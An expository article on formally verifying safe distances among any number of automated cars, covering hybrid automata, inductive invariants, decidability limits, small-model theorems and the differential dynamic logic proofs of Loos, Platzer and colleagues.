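# Proving car-following and lane-changing safe for any number of vehicles

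## The problem: safe distances among an unlimited number of cars

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system never enters a forbidden state. In automated driving, the system is a road full of computer-controlled cars, and the forbidden state is a collision or, more cautiously, two cars in one lane with less than some minimum distance between them. Researchers have worked on such proofs since the 1990s. Much of the difficulty is that the number of cars isn't known in advance. Cars join and leave a motorway all day, so a proof for exactly forty cars is of little use. The practical reason for wanting a proof, according to Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011) in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, is that a car control system might do more harm than good if nobody has first established that it works reliably.

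Take two cars on one lane, and measure positions in metres along the road. The safety property is that the gap never falls below a constant d_s:

pos(leader) − pos(follower) ≥ d_s

Cars are points in this description, so d_s must include a car's length plus any desired margin. In the examples below, d_s is 20 metres.

### All pairs, or only the car in front

With more than two cars there are two natural ways to state the property, and Damm, Horbach and Sofronie-Stokkermans (2016), in *Decidability of Verification of Safety Properties of Spatial Families*, use both. The all-pairs form is the one that a road authority would want:

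for all cars i and j on the same lane, if pos(i) > pos(j), then pos(i) − pos(j) ≥ d_s.

The front-car form involves only neighbours. It relies on a sensor pointer, front(i), which gives the car that car i currently takes to be the next one ahead, or the value nil if it sees none:

for every car i, if front(i) is not nil, then pos(front(i)) − pos(i) ≥ d_s.

A hundred cars in one lane make 4,950 pairs but only 99 gaps between neighbours. Requiring each car to keep a safe distance only from the car in front is also closer to what a real car can measure. The question is whether this is enough to keep every pair of cars safe.

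Cars A, B and C are on one lane at 0, 30 and 55 metres, with front(A) = B and front(B) = C. If the safe distance d_s is 20 metres, the two gaps of 30 and 25 metres are both above it. The distance from A to C is the sum of the gaps, so it is at least 40 metres whenever each gap is at least 20. In a line of any length, the same addition shows that a car k places ahead is at least k times d_s away. The argument requires every pointer to give the nearest car ahead on the same lane, because otherwise the chain of pointers starting at A could skip a car in front of A.

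Now let B start on the other lane, at 8 metres, so that front(A) = C. B changes lane and correctly takes C as its front car, but A has not yet refreshed its pointer, which still gives C. The front-car form compares A with C (55 metres) and B with C (47 metres), and it is true because both comparisons succeed. The all-pairs form is false because A and B are 8 metres apart on the same lane.

An outdated pointer can also cause the opposite error. Damm and colleagues point out that directly after a lane change, front(i) may give a car that is now on a different lane, and a small gap to that car is not dangerous. The front-car form can therefore replace the all-pairs form only with some guarantee about when cars refresh their pointers. The all-pairs form is also slightly incomplete because, read literally, it does not cover two cars at exactly the same position on the same lane, where neither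 is ahead of the other.

### A car as a hybrid automaton

Proving anything about the gap between cars requires a model of how they move. The usual choice is a hybrid automaton, which has a finite set of modes. Quantities change continuously within a mode and may change instantly between modes. Damm and colleagues describe a car with two modes, one in which it approaches the car ahead and one in which it falls back. They don't give values for the threshold distances, so the numbers in the table are only for illustration.

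| Mode | Mode invariant | Speeds during a flow | Guard of the jump to the other mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | gap ≥ 20 | between 0 and 100, and at least the speed of the car in front | gap ≤ 30 |
| Fall back | gap ≤ 60 | at least 0, and at most the speed of the car in front | gap ≥ 50 |

A flow is a period of continuous change during which every car stays in its mode. Suppose the gap is 80 metres, the follower drives at 30 metres per second in approach mode, and the car in front drives at 25. After ten seconds the gap is 30 metres. A jump, an instantaneous change of mode, is now possible because its guard (the condition that must hold for it to happen) is true. The follower can still stay in approach mode as long as the mode invariant, a condition that must hold throughout the automaton's time in that mode, is true. After twelve seconds the gap is 20 metres, the smallest the invariant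 allows at these speeds, so the follower must jump before any more time passes. If the follower instead jumps at 30 metres and drops to 20 metres per second, the gap is back at 50 metres four seconds later and the follower may return to approach mode. The distance between the two thresholds keeps it from constantly switching back and forth. A lane change is also a jump, one that changes the car's lane number but not its position.

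A run of the automaton is a sequence of flows and jumps from an allowed starting state. The table gives only bounds on speeds, so the automaton has very many runs, and a proof about it covers every controller that stays within those bounds.

This car is a linear hybrid automaton because its conditions and its bounds on rates of change are all linear inequalities. The definition in *On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata* (Sofronie-Stokkermans and Marohn, 2025) also requires that the bounds on rates not depend on the current values of the variables, though they may depend on the mode. This excludes the usual description of a braking car, in which position changes at the rate v while v also changes. In the example, the follower slowed from 30 to 20 metres per second instantly, which the model allows but a real car cannot do.

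### Why tests and small cases do not settle it

A simulation computes one run at a time, but even two cars have infinitely many possible runs, since positions and speeds are real numbers and a jump may occur at any moment while its guard is true. Simulation can therefore find a violation but cannot show that none exists. Loos and colleagues criticize earlier simulation studies of lane changes and merging for this reason, saying they tested safety only partially.

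Separate proofs for two, three and four cars do not show that longer lines are safe. Suppose cars drive 25 metres apart and must stay at least 20 metres apart. When the first car brakes, the first gap shrinks by 1 metre, the second by 2, the third by 3 and so on, because each car reacts late to a car that itself reacted late. The fifth gap shrinks to 20 metres, which is still allowed, but the sixth shrinks to 19, so a line of seven cars is the first to be unsafe. These numbers are invented, but Loos and colleagues warn that in some models reaction delays can add up along a line of closely spaced cars until there is a crash. They therefore prove that each car is safely behind all the cars ahead of it, not only its direct leader.

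Lane changes are a second case where checking only a few cars can mislead. A car changing lanes needs a gap, which can be made by having the car ahead of the gap speed up and the car behind it slow down. This manoeuvre is safe when checked on its own, with three cars. Loos and colleagues consider two such lane changes at the same time, with a single car between the two that are merging. That car is asked both to slow down and to speed up. It cannot do both, so two manoeuvres that are each safe alone become dangerous when they share a car.

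Checking every case does not work either. If each car has two modes, n cars have 2^n combinations of modes, which is 4 for two cars, 1,024 for ten, and more than 10^30 for a hundred. In each combination, the gaps between cars can take infinitely many values, and if n has no limit, the checking never ends. Checking small groups is enough only if a theorem shows that any failure among n cars already occurs in some small group. Such theorems exist for certain models, but they need their own proofs.

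### Properties that survive every step

The standard way to avoid checking an endless list of cases is induction. An inductive invariant is a property that is true at the start and that every possible step preserves, so it remains true however long the system runs. The steps of a hybrid automaton are its jumps and flows, and a flow must preserve the property throughout, not only at its end.

A property can be true in every state the system reaches and still not be inductive, and much of the work in this field comes from that gap. Bradley's *Understanding IC3* gives a small example. A program starts with x = 1 and y = 1, then repeatedly and simultaneously replaces x by x + 1 and y by y + x. The successive values of (x, y) are (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 4), (4, 7), (5, 11), and so on. Although y is always at least 1, the property y ≥ 1 is not inductive, because the state x = −1, y = 1 satisfies it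 and one step later y is 0. The program never reaches that state, but an induction step that assumes only y ≥ 1 cannot exclude it.

The remedy is to prove a stronger property. The property x ≥ 0 is inductive by itself, and it ensures that y never decreases, so "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1" is inductive. When Bradley changes the program so that x becomes x + y, neither x ≥ 0 nor y ≥ 1 is inductive alone, but the two together are.

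The same thing happens with cars. Let g be the gap and c the speed at which the follower is closing it, in whole metres per second. Every second the gap shrinks by c, and then the follower reduces c by 1 until it reaches 0. From g = 40 and c = 4 the gap goes 40, 36, 33, 31, 30 and stays there. So g ≥ 20 is always true. It is not inductive, because from g = 20 and c = 4 the next gap is 16. The follower will still lose c + (c − 1) + … + 1 = c(c + 1)/2 metres before it stops closing in, which suggests the stronger property

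g − c(c + 1)/2 ≥ 20.

At the start, the left side is 40 − 10 = 30. One step reduces both the gap and the distance still to be lost by c metres, so the left side does not change. The stronger property is inductive, and it implies g ≥ 20. In general, a safe gap has to depend on speed, so the invariant of Loos and colleagues compares the points where the two cars would stop.

Checking a proposed invariant is different from computing every state a system can reach. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) defines the reachable states by starting with the initial states and repeatedly adding everything that one jump or flow can reach from them. This process may never stop, and for linear hybrid automata in general, no algorithm can decide whether a given state is reachable. An invariant check covers only one step from an arbitrary state that satisfies the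 property, but somebody has to supply a good candidate. If the check fails, the system may still be safe, as Bradley's program shows.

### Proof as a failed search for a counterexample

A one-step check can be done by testing whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of values makes it true. The formula combines three conditions: the property holds before the step, the step follows the rules of the automaton, and the property fails afterwards. Any values that satisfy the formula are a counterexample, and if it is unsatisfiable, the step preserves the property.

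For the two-mode follower, with lane changes left out, let g₀ be the gap before a step and g₁ the gap after it. The property to check is that the gap is at least 20:

- Flow in fall-back mode: g₀ ≥ 20, g₁ ≥ g₀ and g₁ < 20. The first two conditions give g₁ ≥ 20, which contradicts the third.
- Flow in approach mode: g₀ ≥ 20, g₁ ≤ g₀, g₁ ≥ 20 and g₁ < 20. Here the mode invariant contradicts the last condition.
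- Change between the two modes: g₀ ≥ 20, g₁ = g₀ and g₁ < 20, which is again impossible.

This proves the property for every run in which the gap is at least 20 at the start. If a designer lowers the mode invariant of approach mode to gap ≥ 15, the second formula becomes satisfiable. For example, the follower can reduce the gap from g₀ = 20 to g₁ = 16 by driving 4 metres per second faster than the car in front for one second.

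The formulas for flows refer only to the two endpoints of a flow, although a flow passes through infinitely many moments. Sofronie-Stokkermans and Marohn state a theorem that justifies this for linear hybrid automata. Any moment of a flow is also the end of a shorter flow, so checking the endpoints of every flow also catches violations along the way. Conversely, if two endpoints satisfy the formula, the straight line between them is a permitted flow, because its constant rate respects the bounds and a conjunction of linear inequalities that holds at both ends of a line holds all along it.

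Programs called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers do this work. Barrett and Tinelli's *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* defines the problem as determining whether a first-order formula is satisfiable with respect to some logical theory. A first-order formula is a statement built with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is". The theory fixes what symbols such as + and ≤ mean, for instance as arithmetic on real numbers. In the most common design, one component handles the "and", "or" and "not" and passes the resulting lists of inequalities to a second component, which checks whether the inequalities in each list can all be true together. Z3 and cvc5 are two widely used SMT solvers.

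How long such a search can take is a matter for complexity theory, and five of its terms recur in the literature on safe distances:

- A class of questions is decidable if some algorithm always answers them correctly in finite time.
- PTIME is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial, such as n², in the size n of the input.
- NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can verify a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one may take much longer.
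- PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.
- EXPTIME is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in at most 2 to the power p(n) steps, for some polynomial p.

PTIME is contained in NP, NP in PSPACE, and PSPACE in EXPTIME. Deciding whether a list of linear inequalities over the real numbers, like the lists for the follower, has a solution is in PTIME. If the formula also contains "or", the problem is in NP. For a single linear hybrid automaton with known numbers, Sofronie-Stokkermans and Marohn conclude that checking whether a conjunction of linear inequalities is an inductive invariant takes polynomial time. If some coefficients are unknown constants, the bound rises to exponential time, because an unknown speed multiplied by an unknown duration is not linear.

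These bounds are for one automaton. With an unlimited number of cars, the negation of the safety property is still the simple statement that some car c has too small a gap after the step. But the assumption that the safety property held before the step is a statement about every car, and so are the rules of motion. A solver has to choose which cars to substitute into those statements, and there are infinitely many candidates. A general-purpose solver chooses by rules of thumb and may return "unknown". Sofronie-Stokkermans and Marohn avoid this in cases where a theorem gives in advance a finite list of substitutions guaranteed to be enough.

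## What could be decided automatically, 1995 to 2012

A person still has to find the invariant before a program can check it. In the early 1990s researchers hoped for full automation, with a program that could take any hybrid automaton and any set of bad states and determine whether the automaton can reach them. The computer scientists Alur and Dill had such an algorithm for timed automata, in which every variable is a clock that runs at rate 1. Henzinger and colleagues, who published a first version of their results in 1995, worked out how far beyond clocks such an algorithm can go, and models of cars turned out to be outside that range.

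### Boxes and resets

A hybrid automaton is rectangular if each of its conditions bounds one variable or its rate of change by constants, so that the permitted values and the permitted rates each form a box. In an example from Henzinger and colleagues, the water level in a tank falls by 2 to 4 centimetres per second or rises by 1 to 3, depending on a valve.

A rectangular automaton is initialized if every jump that changes a variable's permitted rates also resets that variable to a value from a fixed interval, regardless of its old value. The tank isn't initialized, because turning a valve changes how fast the water level can rise or fall without resetting the level.

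For initialized rectangular automata, reachability is decidable in PSPACE. The proof turns the automaton into a timed automaton in three steps:

1. Two variables replace each original one and track its lowest and highest possible value. If x starts at 0 and grows at a rate between 3 and 5, the low variable runs at rate 3 and the high one at rate 5, so after two seconds they give the range from 6 to 10. If a jump then requires x to be at least 8, the low variable moves up to 8.
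2. Every variable now has a single rate in each mode, and dividing by that rate turns it into a clock. A change of rate changes the scale, which does no harm because the reset puts a known constant in place of the old value.
3. Variables with rate 0 can't be rescaled. But each stands still at one of finitely many constants, so the automaton can record that constant as part of its mode.

An automaton with n variables becomes a timed automaton with at most 2n + 1 clocks. Alur and Dill's method works on the result because it needs only the whole-number part of each clock's reading, up to the largest constant K in the model, and the order of the fractional parts. With m modes and c clocks, that makes roughly m · c! · Kᶜ cases. For two modes and K = 10, three clocks give 12,000 cases and ten clocks give more than 7 × 10¹⁶. The algorithm stays within PSPACE because it stores only the current case,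 not the whole list.

### One variable with two speeds

Without the resets, reachability is undecidable, even if every variable but one is a clock. Henzinger and colleagues prove this by showing that these automata can imitate all two-counter machines, which are simple programs with two whole-number counters and three kinds of instruction: add one, subtract one, and branch if a counter is zero. No algorithm can tell for every such program whether it ever halts, so no algorithm can decide reachability for automata that can imitate them all.

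For the imitation, the automaton must store a counter value u of unlimited size. It stores u as the reading 2^(1−u) of a clock c, so that 0 becomes 2, 1 becomes 1, 2 becomes 1/2, 3 becomes 1/4 and so on. It also has a variable z that can run at rate 2 or at rate 1. Because clocks never stop, the automaton resets each one to 0 when it reaches 4, so that after each four-second round the clock is back at its starting value.

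To subtract one from the counter, the automaton has to double c. Suppose c is 1 at the start of a round:

- In the first round c reaches 4 after three seconds and returns to 0, and at that moment the automaton also sets z to 0. With z running at rate 2, the round ends with c = 1 and z = 2.
- In the second round z keeps its value of 2 but runs at rate 1. It reaches 4 after two seconds, and the automaton then sets both z and c to 0. Two seconds later the round ends with c = 2.

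The counter has gone from 1 to 0. Using the two speeds in the opposite order halves c, which adds one to the counter. The construction breaks the definition of "initialized" at a single point, where z changes its rate but keeps its value. All the variables stay within a small fixed range, and the unlimited counter fits because there are infinitely many numbers between 0 and 2. The argument therefore relies on clocks of unlimited precision, which no real car has, so the result is about the mathematical model.

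Any two different rates suffice, including 1 and 0, which make z a stopwatch. Cassez and Larsen show in *The Impressive Power of Stopwatches* that for every linear hybrid automaton, there is a timed automaton with stopwatches and unobservable steps that accepts exactly the same timed sequences of events. Adding these two features to timed automata therefore gives the full expressive power of linear hybrid automata, rather than something in between.

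### What a model of cars needs

Henzinger and colleagues also relax the box shape while keeping the resets. Each relaxation makes reachability undecidable, and a natural model of car-following requires most of them.

| Relaxation | What is enough for undecidability | Where it occurs with cars |
|---|---|---|
| A variable keeps its value when its rate changes | Clocks and one variable with two rates | A follower that slows down doesn't get a new position |
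| A jump copies one variable into another | Clocks and one variable with a constant rate other than 1 | A sensor stores the position it last measured |
| Conditions compare two variables | Clocks and one variable with a constant rate other than 1 | A guard concerns the distance between two positions |
| The rate of one variable limits that of another | Clocks and three other variables | A car in approach mode is at least as fast as the car in front |

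The model of Damm and colleagues has two kinds of sensor. One gives a stored measurement, and the other always gives the neighbour's current position. A model that uses only the second kind does not need copying.

With two cars, a modeller can avoid some of the other relaxations by using the gap as the variable. The gap shrinks by 0 to 100 metres per second in approach mode and grows by 0 to 100 metres per second in fall-back mode, and both conditions are box-shaped. But the gap keeps its value when the mode changes, so the automaton isn't initialized. With three cars, the two gaps are no longer independent, because the middle car's speed affects both.

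A particular car controller may still be possible to analyze, because undecidability applies to a class of automata as a whole. The two-mode follower, for example, falls outside the decidable class, but three short contradictions were enough to prove it safe. Computing the reachable states step by step can also be worthwhile, since the search finds a collision whenever one is possible and runs forever only in some of the cases where none is. Henzinger's group built this procedure into a tool called HyTech and used it on, among other things, a communication protocol in Philips audio equipment.

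### Easier questions about one automaton

One way around the obstacle is to consider only a limited period of time. *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012) studies rectangular automata whose rates are never negative, for which it is decidable whether a bad state is reachable within a given time. The restriction on rates suits cars on a motorway, which only move forward, but a rectangular condition cannot express the gap between two cars because the gap is a difference of two variables.

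Damm, Ihlemann and Sofronie-Stokkermans chose a different restriction in 2011. They kept linear conditions in full, comparisons and linked speeds included, and limited the way in which an automaton may switch modes. In the class they called reasonable, an automaton enters each mode well inside its mode invariant and can't leave again at once. Peuter, Marohn and Sofronie-Stokkermans (2023), in *On the Verification of Parametric Systems*, restate this condition under the name chatter-freedom. Each mode has an inner envelope, which is its mode invariant with a safety margin. An automaton is chatter-free with minimal dwelling time ε, where ε is greater than 0, if

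- every jump into a mode leads to a state in the inner envelope of that mode, and
- during a flow that starts in the inner envelope, no guard of a jump out of the mode becomes true in less than time ε.

Their example is a simplified chemical plant. Two substances flow into a tank, each at a rate between 1 and 2, and the plant begins to heat the tank once the total reaches a set level. The total rises by at most 4 per unit of time, so if it is inside an inner envelope that stops 4 units below the set level, heating cannot begin for at least one unit of time. The plant also empties the tank if the amounts of the two substances differ too much. That difference changes at a rate of at most 1, so a margin of 1 gives the same guarantee.

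The two-mode follower also passes the test, as long as no car drives faster than 100 metres per second. It enters fall-back mode at a gap of at most 30 metres and can leave only once the gap reaches 50, which takes at least 0.2 seconds. It enters approach mode at a gap of at least 50 metres and can leave only once the gap shrinks to 30, which also takes at least 0.2 seconds. If both thresholds were 40 metres, a follower with a gap of exactly 40 could switch back and forth endlessly while no time passed, and no positive ε would exist.

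Damm, Ihlemann and Sofronie-Stokkermans showed that, for reasonable automata, safety properties that are conjunctions of linear inequalities can be checked in polynomial time, provided that every run starts in some inner envelope. Every jump lands in an envelope, so it is enough to check one flow from each envelope, however long the run.

In a braking mode that lasts at most two seconds, suppose the gap shrinks by at most 5 metres per second. "The gap is at least 20 metres" is not inductive here, because a gap of 20 metres at the start of braking can become 10. If the inner envelope requires a gap of at least 30 metres and a timer at 0, the gap cannot fall below 20 metres before the mode ends. The check then involves only a single flow and doesn't require inventing a stronger invariant. Someone must still choose the envelope, but a designer who sets a controller's thresholds has usually thought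 about that already.

The running time is polynomial because each inequality in the property requires one check per mode and one per jump, and each check tests whether a list of linear inequalities has a solution. Testing whether an automaton is reasonable also takes polynomial time, because both parts of the definition translate into such lists.

The minimal dwelling time also helps decide whether every run that starts in an allowed state reaches a safe state within a given time. If every stay in a mode lasts at least 0.2 seconds, a run of ten seconds contains at most 50 jumps. An algorithm can guess the sequence of jumps and solve the corresponding inequalities, which puts the search for a counterexample in NP. If the model has unknown constants, the search takes at most exponential time.

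All of this concerns a single automaton. The condition fits badly with traffic, because a car can't guarantee its own dwelling time if other cars can change the gap instantly. If a follower has just entered approach mode with a gap of 55 metres and another car moves in 25 metres ahead of it, the guard for falling back becomes true immediately, whatever margin the designer chose.

### From one automaton to any number

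For programs with finitely many states, methods for verifying any number of components are older than the work on hybrid automata. Many of them establish a cutoff, a number c such that if a property holds for every system of up to c components, it holds for systems of every size. Suppose two threads can enter a section of code that only one should run at a time, but only after a third thread has cleared a flag. Testing with two threads would miss this error, which requires three. A cutoff of three would guarantee that no error requires more than three threads to appear.

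Damm and colleagues trace this line of work back to Emerson and Srinivasan, who in 1990 gave a temporal logic for programs with any number of similar processes and proved a small model property for it. In 2010 Kaiser and colleagues used a cutoff for programs in which any number of threads share variables. Unlike cars, the components in these results have no positions or speeds, so an argument that relies on each component having only a few possible states does not carry over directly to cars.

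*A Classification of Symbolic Transition Systems* contains an early result that does include continuous change. It extends a previous result about timed automata to networks of a finite controller and any number of identical rectangular automata, each with a single variable. In effect, a rule of such a network lets a group of automata jump together if they are in suitable states, whichever automata they are. This suits a pool of interchangeable processes but not cars on a road, where it matters whether the car that brakes is directly ahead or two kilometres away.

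Trains have neighbours in the required sense. Damm and colleagues credit Sofronie-Stokkermans (2009) and Faber and colleagues (2010) with modularity and cutoff results for trains on a complex network of tracks. Railways are an easier case than motorways because a train cannot swerve onto the next track to overtake, and the track layout determines which train can follow which.

*A Small Model Theorem for Rectangular Hybrid Automata Networks* (Johnson and Mitra, 2012) is the closest forerunner of a method for cars. Each automaton in these networks has a finite set of pointers to other automata and can read their states. The theorem reduces verifying a network with arbitrarily many automata to verifying networks with finitely many.

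Fischer's algorithm, one of the test cases, shows why a reduction like this is plausible. It uses a shared variable and waiting times to keep two processes from being in a critical section at once. Suppose the one-step check of that property fails in a network of 1,000 processes. The counterexample has two processes in the critical section after the step, and perhaps a third that the shared variable refers to. Before the step, the property held for every pair of processes, so it still holds for every pair among these three if the other 997 are deleted. The rules for flows also apply to every process, so the three still obey them and form a counterexample by themselves.

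Pointers make the deletion harder, because a remaining process may point to a deleted one. A proof has to keep every process whose state the formula refers to through a pointer, and redirect the remaining pointers without breaking any rule. A formula of fixed length can refer to only a fixed number of such states, so the number of processes to keep does not grow with the network. The argument, which is about single steps, makes the check of a proposed invariant finite but does not supply the invariant.

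Johnson and Mitra built a prototype called Passel, which uses the solver Z3 to check inductive invariants automatically. Besides Fischer's algorithm, they applied their result to a protocol from the Small Aircraft Transportation System, to prove invariants and to find counterexamples to false ones. In a follow-up, Johnson and Mitra (2014) computed reachable states for networks of a given size, in some cases with hundreds of automata. Their algorithm overestimates the set of reachable states, so a network it finds safe is safe, but a violation it reports may not be real.

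Damm and colleagues point out two restrictions that keep the 2012 theorem from covering their cars. The first is that variables must change at constant rates, which rules out a car that may drive at any speed up to 100 and whose speed has to stay above or below that of the car in front.

The second restriction is that a discrete step changes exactly one automaton. When a car moves into a gap, the car behind it has a new front car and the car ahead has a new back car. Cars in the lane it left also have new neighbours. Under this restriction, each of these cars refreshes its pointers in a separate step. Between those steps some pointers are out of date, as they were when two cars 8 metres apart went unnoticed. The restriction also prevents two cars from changing lanes at the same instant. Damm and colleagues later proved a small model property for cars that allows simultaneous jumps and a single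 step that refreshes every car's sensors.

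## Machine-checked proofs for strings of cars and whole highways, 1997 to 2013

The automatic methods described so far exclude gradual braking. Other researchers modeled it and accepted that a person would have to help find the proofs. Their work grew out of plans for automated highways.

### Platoons and gentle collisions

In the 1990s California's PATH research programme studied highways on which computer-controlled vehicles drive in platoons, lines of vehicles only 1 or 2 metres apart. If the first vehicle brakes hard, those behind it may be unable to avoid a collision, but at such short distances they touch before their speeds differ much. Safety proofs for platoons therefore accepted gentle collisions, commonly those with a speed difference of at most 3 metres per second at impact.

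In 1997 Dolginova and Lynch studied two platoons on a single track, where the second closes in to join the first. They gave conditions on the second platoon's controller that rule out collisions above an allowed relative speed, whatever the first platoon does. Loos and colleagues point out that this proof still allows collisions at low relative speed and doesn't cover a third platoon.

Lygeros and Lynch studied longer lines of vehicles in a 1998 paper. Their 2000 report, *Conditions for Safe Deceleration of Strings of Vehicles*, analyzes one emergency manoeuvre. The first vehicle brakes as hard as it can until it stops, and every other vehicle does the same once it learns of the emergency. No collision happens if all the vehicles start at the same speed, none reacts late, and each can brake at least as hard as every vehicle ahead of it. Otherwise, safety depends on how much the vehicles'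 braking abilities differ.

Suppose two vehicles start 1 metre apart at the same speed, and the one behind brakes more weakly by δ m/s². If both are still moving when they touch, their speeds differ by √(2δ) metres per second, which reaches the limit of 3 metres per second when δ is 4.5. With three vehicles, the middle one can pass an impact on, as if the last vehicle had hit the first after closing a gap of 2 metres. The permitted difference in braking drops to 2.25 m/s². For vehicles that drive at 25 metres per second and brake at up to 9 m/s², Lygeros and Lynch calculate that a platoon of five or more is safe only if the brakes differ by at most 1.125 m/s². They consider this rather restrictive for the vehicles on ordinary highways, even in perfect road conditions.

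Both proofs were done by hand and cover a particular manoeuvre. Loos and colleagues also object that in the 1998 proof all vehicles react at the same instant, which is unrealistic. They aimed to prove that no collisions occur when cars can accelerate, brake and change lanes freely within stated limits.

### A whole road as one program

Such a proof needs a language for describing the road. In *A Complete Axiomatization of Quantified Differential Dynamic Logic for Distributed Hybrid Systems*, Platzer (2012) develops one in which a single program describes any number of cars. Platzer writes x(i), v(i) and a(i) for the position, speed and acceleration of car i, and uses "∀i : C", meaning "for every car i", to apply one instruction to all the cars at once. A model with separate variables for each car has to fix the number of cars in advance.

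| Program | Effect |
|---|---|
| ∀i : C a(i) := −b | Every car starts to brake at rate b at the same instant |
| ∀i : C (x(i)′ = v(i), v(i)′ = a(i) & v(i) ≥ 0) | All cars move for some length of time, and none rolls backwards |
| ?H | The run continues only if condition H is true |
| α ∪ β | Either α or β runs |
| α; β | First α runs, then β |
| α∗ | α runs any number of times, possibly zero |

The notation x(i)′ means the rate of change of x(i). In hybrid automata, an assignment corresponds to a jump, a test such as ?H to the jump's guard, a differential equation to a flow, and the condition after "&" to a mode invariant.

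The logic adds formulas written [α]φ, which mean that φ is true in every state that program α can reach. A safety theorem then has the form "if the cars start safely, then [road] they are at a safe distance". Like the proof for the two-mode follower, it covers every controller that stays within the program's limits.

Cars can also enter and leave the road. The logic has an infinite supply of possible cars, each with a flag that is 1 if the car is on the road and 0 if it isn't. Only finitely many flags are 1 at any time. To add a car, the program picks one whose flag is 0 and sets the flag to 1. Every instruction for "all cars" then includes that car.

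Platzer proves that cars never collide on a simple road of this kind, however many arrive. A new car may appear only if, for any two cars, the one ahead is at least as fast as the one behind and accelerates at least as much. No car can then catch up with another. This condition is far too strict as a traffic rule, because no car could approach a slower one, but the result shows that one proof can cover an unlimited number of arrivals.

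Each proof rule removes one piece of the program. To prove a property of α ∪ β, one proves it for α and for β separately. Proving a property of a repetition requires an inductive invariant. For a differential equation with a known solution, the rule substitutes the solution, and one then proves that the property holds for every duration t. For example, a car braking from speed v at rate b covers v·t − b·t²/2 metres in t seconds, as long as it is still moving.

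When no program is left, the remaining statement is mostly about real numbers. Suppose a follower is closing a gap g at speed c > 0 when it starts braking at rate b, and the leader holds its speed. They never touch if g − c·t + b·t²/2 > 0 for every t ≥ 0. This is equivalent to c² < 2bg, which no longer contains t. Quantifier elimination is the method for finding such equivalents. It always works for statements built from addition, multiplication and comparison of real numbers, but it can take very long.

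### How much room a follower needs

Loos and colleagues use this logic for cars with adaptive cruise control, a system that sets a car's speed according to the car ahead. Four constants describe the cars: the greatest acceleration A, the hardest possible braking B, the braking b that every car can be relied on to achieve, and the longest time ε a car may take to react. B is at least as large as b.

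The worst case for a follower is that the leader starts to brake at rate B just after the follower has decided to accelerate at rate A. For ε seconds the follower doesn't notice. It covers ε·v_f + A·ε²/2 metres in this time and reaches the speed v_f + A·ε. Then it brakes, perhaps only at rate b, which takes another (v_f + A·ε)²/(2b) metres. The leader needs v_l²/(2B) metres to stop. The follower therefore stops behind the leader if

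x_f + ε·v_f + A·ε²/2 + (v_f + A·ε)²/(2b) < x_l + v_l²/(2B).

Expanding the square and collecting terms gives the condition as Loos and colleagues write it:

x_f + v_f²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·v_f) < x_l + v_l²/(2B).

Suppose both cars are driving at 30 metres per second, with A = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 m/s². If ε is 0.1 seconds, the follower covers 3.01 metres before it reacts and 91.2 metres while braking from 30.2 metres per second. The leader can stop in 56.25 metres. The gap must therefore exceed 37.96 metres, or 77.15 metres if ε is 1 second.

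| Braking the follower can rely on | Minimum gap, ε = 0.1 s | Minimum gap, ε = 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| b = 5 m/s² | 37.96 m | 77.15 m |
| b = 8 m/s², the same as the leader's hardest | 3.76 m | 38.75 m |

When the reaction is fast, nearly all of the required distance comes from uncertainty about the brakes. Faster computers and radio links can shorten ε, but they can't remove the 34-metre difference between the two rows in the first column. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a later set of rules for automated cars, uses a minimum distance of the same form.

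The cars are points in this calculation. Adding the car's length to x_f corrects for that.

### The proof for two cars

The follower's controller has three options. It may always brake, with a deceleration between b and B. If the condition above is true, it may choose any acceleration from −B to A. If the car is stopped, the controller may keep it stopped. The leader may always choose any acceleration from −B to A. After at most ε seconds, both cars choose again.

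The inductive invariant is weaker than the condition for accelerating. The follower is "safely behind" the leader if neither car is moving backwards, x_f < x_l, and

x_f + v_f²/(2b) < x_l + v_l²/(2B).

In the example, this requires a gap of more than 33.75 metres. A follower with a gap of 35 metres is therefore safely behind, but it must brake. With a gap of 37 metres, it could safely hold its speed for another 0.1 seconds, which needs only 36.75 metres. The controller still makes it brake, because it uses a single threshold for every action other than braking.

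The invariant compares only the cars' stopping points, but it also rules out a collision before they stop. At the moment of a collision, the follower would be moving at least as fast as the leader and, since b is no larger than B, would need at least as much distance to stop. Its stopping point would then be level with or ahead of the leader's, which contradicts the invariant.

Loos and colleagues proved this level with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. The proof has fifteen cases, depending on whether each car brakes, coasts or accelerates and whether the follower had permission to do so. In the hardest case, the leader brakes at rate B while the follower accelerates at rate A. The controller has checked that the gap is large enough for a flow of ε seconds, but the flow may end after only t seconds, and the invariant must be true then too.

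To prove this case in KeYmaera, Loos and colleagues had to supply an intermediate formula, the controller's condition with t in place of ε. It follows from the original condition because a shorter reaction time never requires a larger gap. KeYmaera then finished the proof almost automatically, with a few interactions to simplify the arithmetic and hide unneeded formulas. The related cases follow because the gap is only safer if the leader brakes less or the follower accelerates less. According to Loos and colleagues, an earlier proof rule by Damm, Hungar and Olderog required proving eighteen conditions by hand for two cars.

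### A lane with any number of cars

On a full lane, every car runs the same controller and treats the nearest car ahead as its leader. A stationary car marks the end of the lane, so every moving car has a leader. Each controller reads only the leader's position and speed and changes only its own car's acceleration, so the order in which the controllers run makes no difference. To show that any car stays safely behind its leader, one can apply the two-car theorem and ignore all the other cars. That theorem allows the leader every possible acceleration, so it still applies when the leader is reacting to another car.

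This covers neighbours only. The rest follows from a chain of inequalities. If car i is safely behind car j, and j is safely behind k, then

x_i + v_i²/(2b) < x_j + v_j²/(2B) ≤ x_j + v_j²/(2b) < x_k + v_k²/(2B),

so i is also safely behind k. The middle step is again true because b is no larger than B. By induction, each car is safely behind every car ahead of it, and late reactions cannot add up along the line.

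The differential equations appear only in the part about two cars. If an engineer replaces the cruise control, only that part needs a new proof, provided the new controller also keeps a car safely behind its leader.

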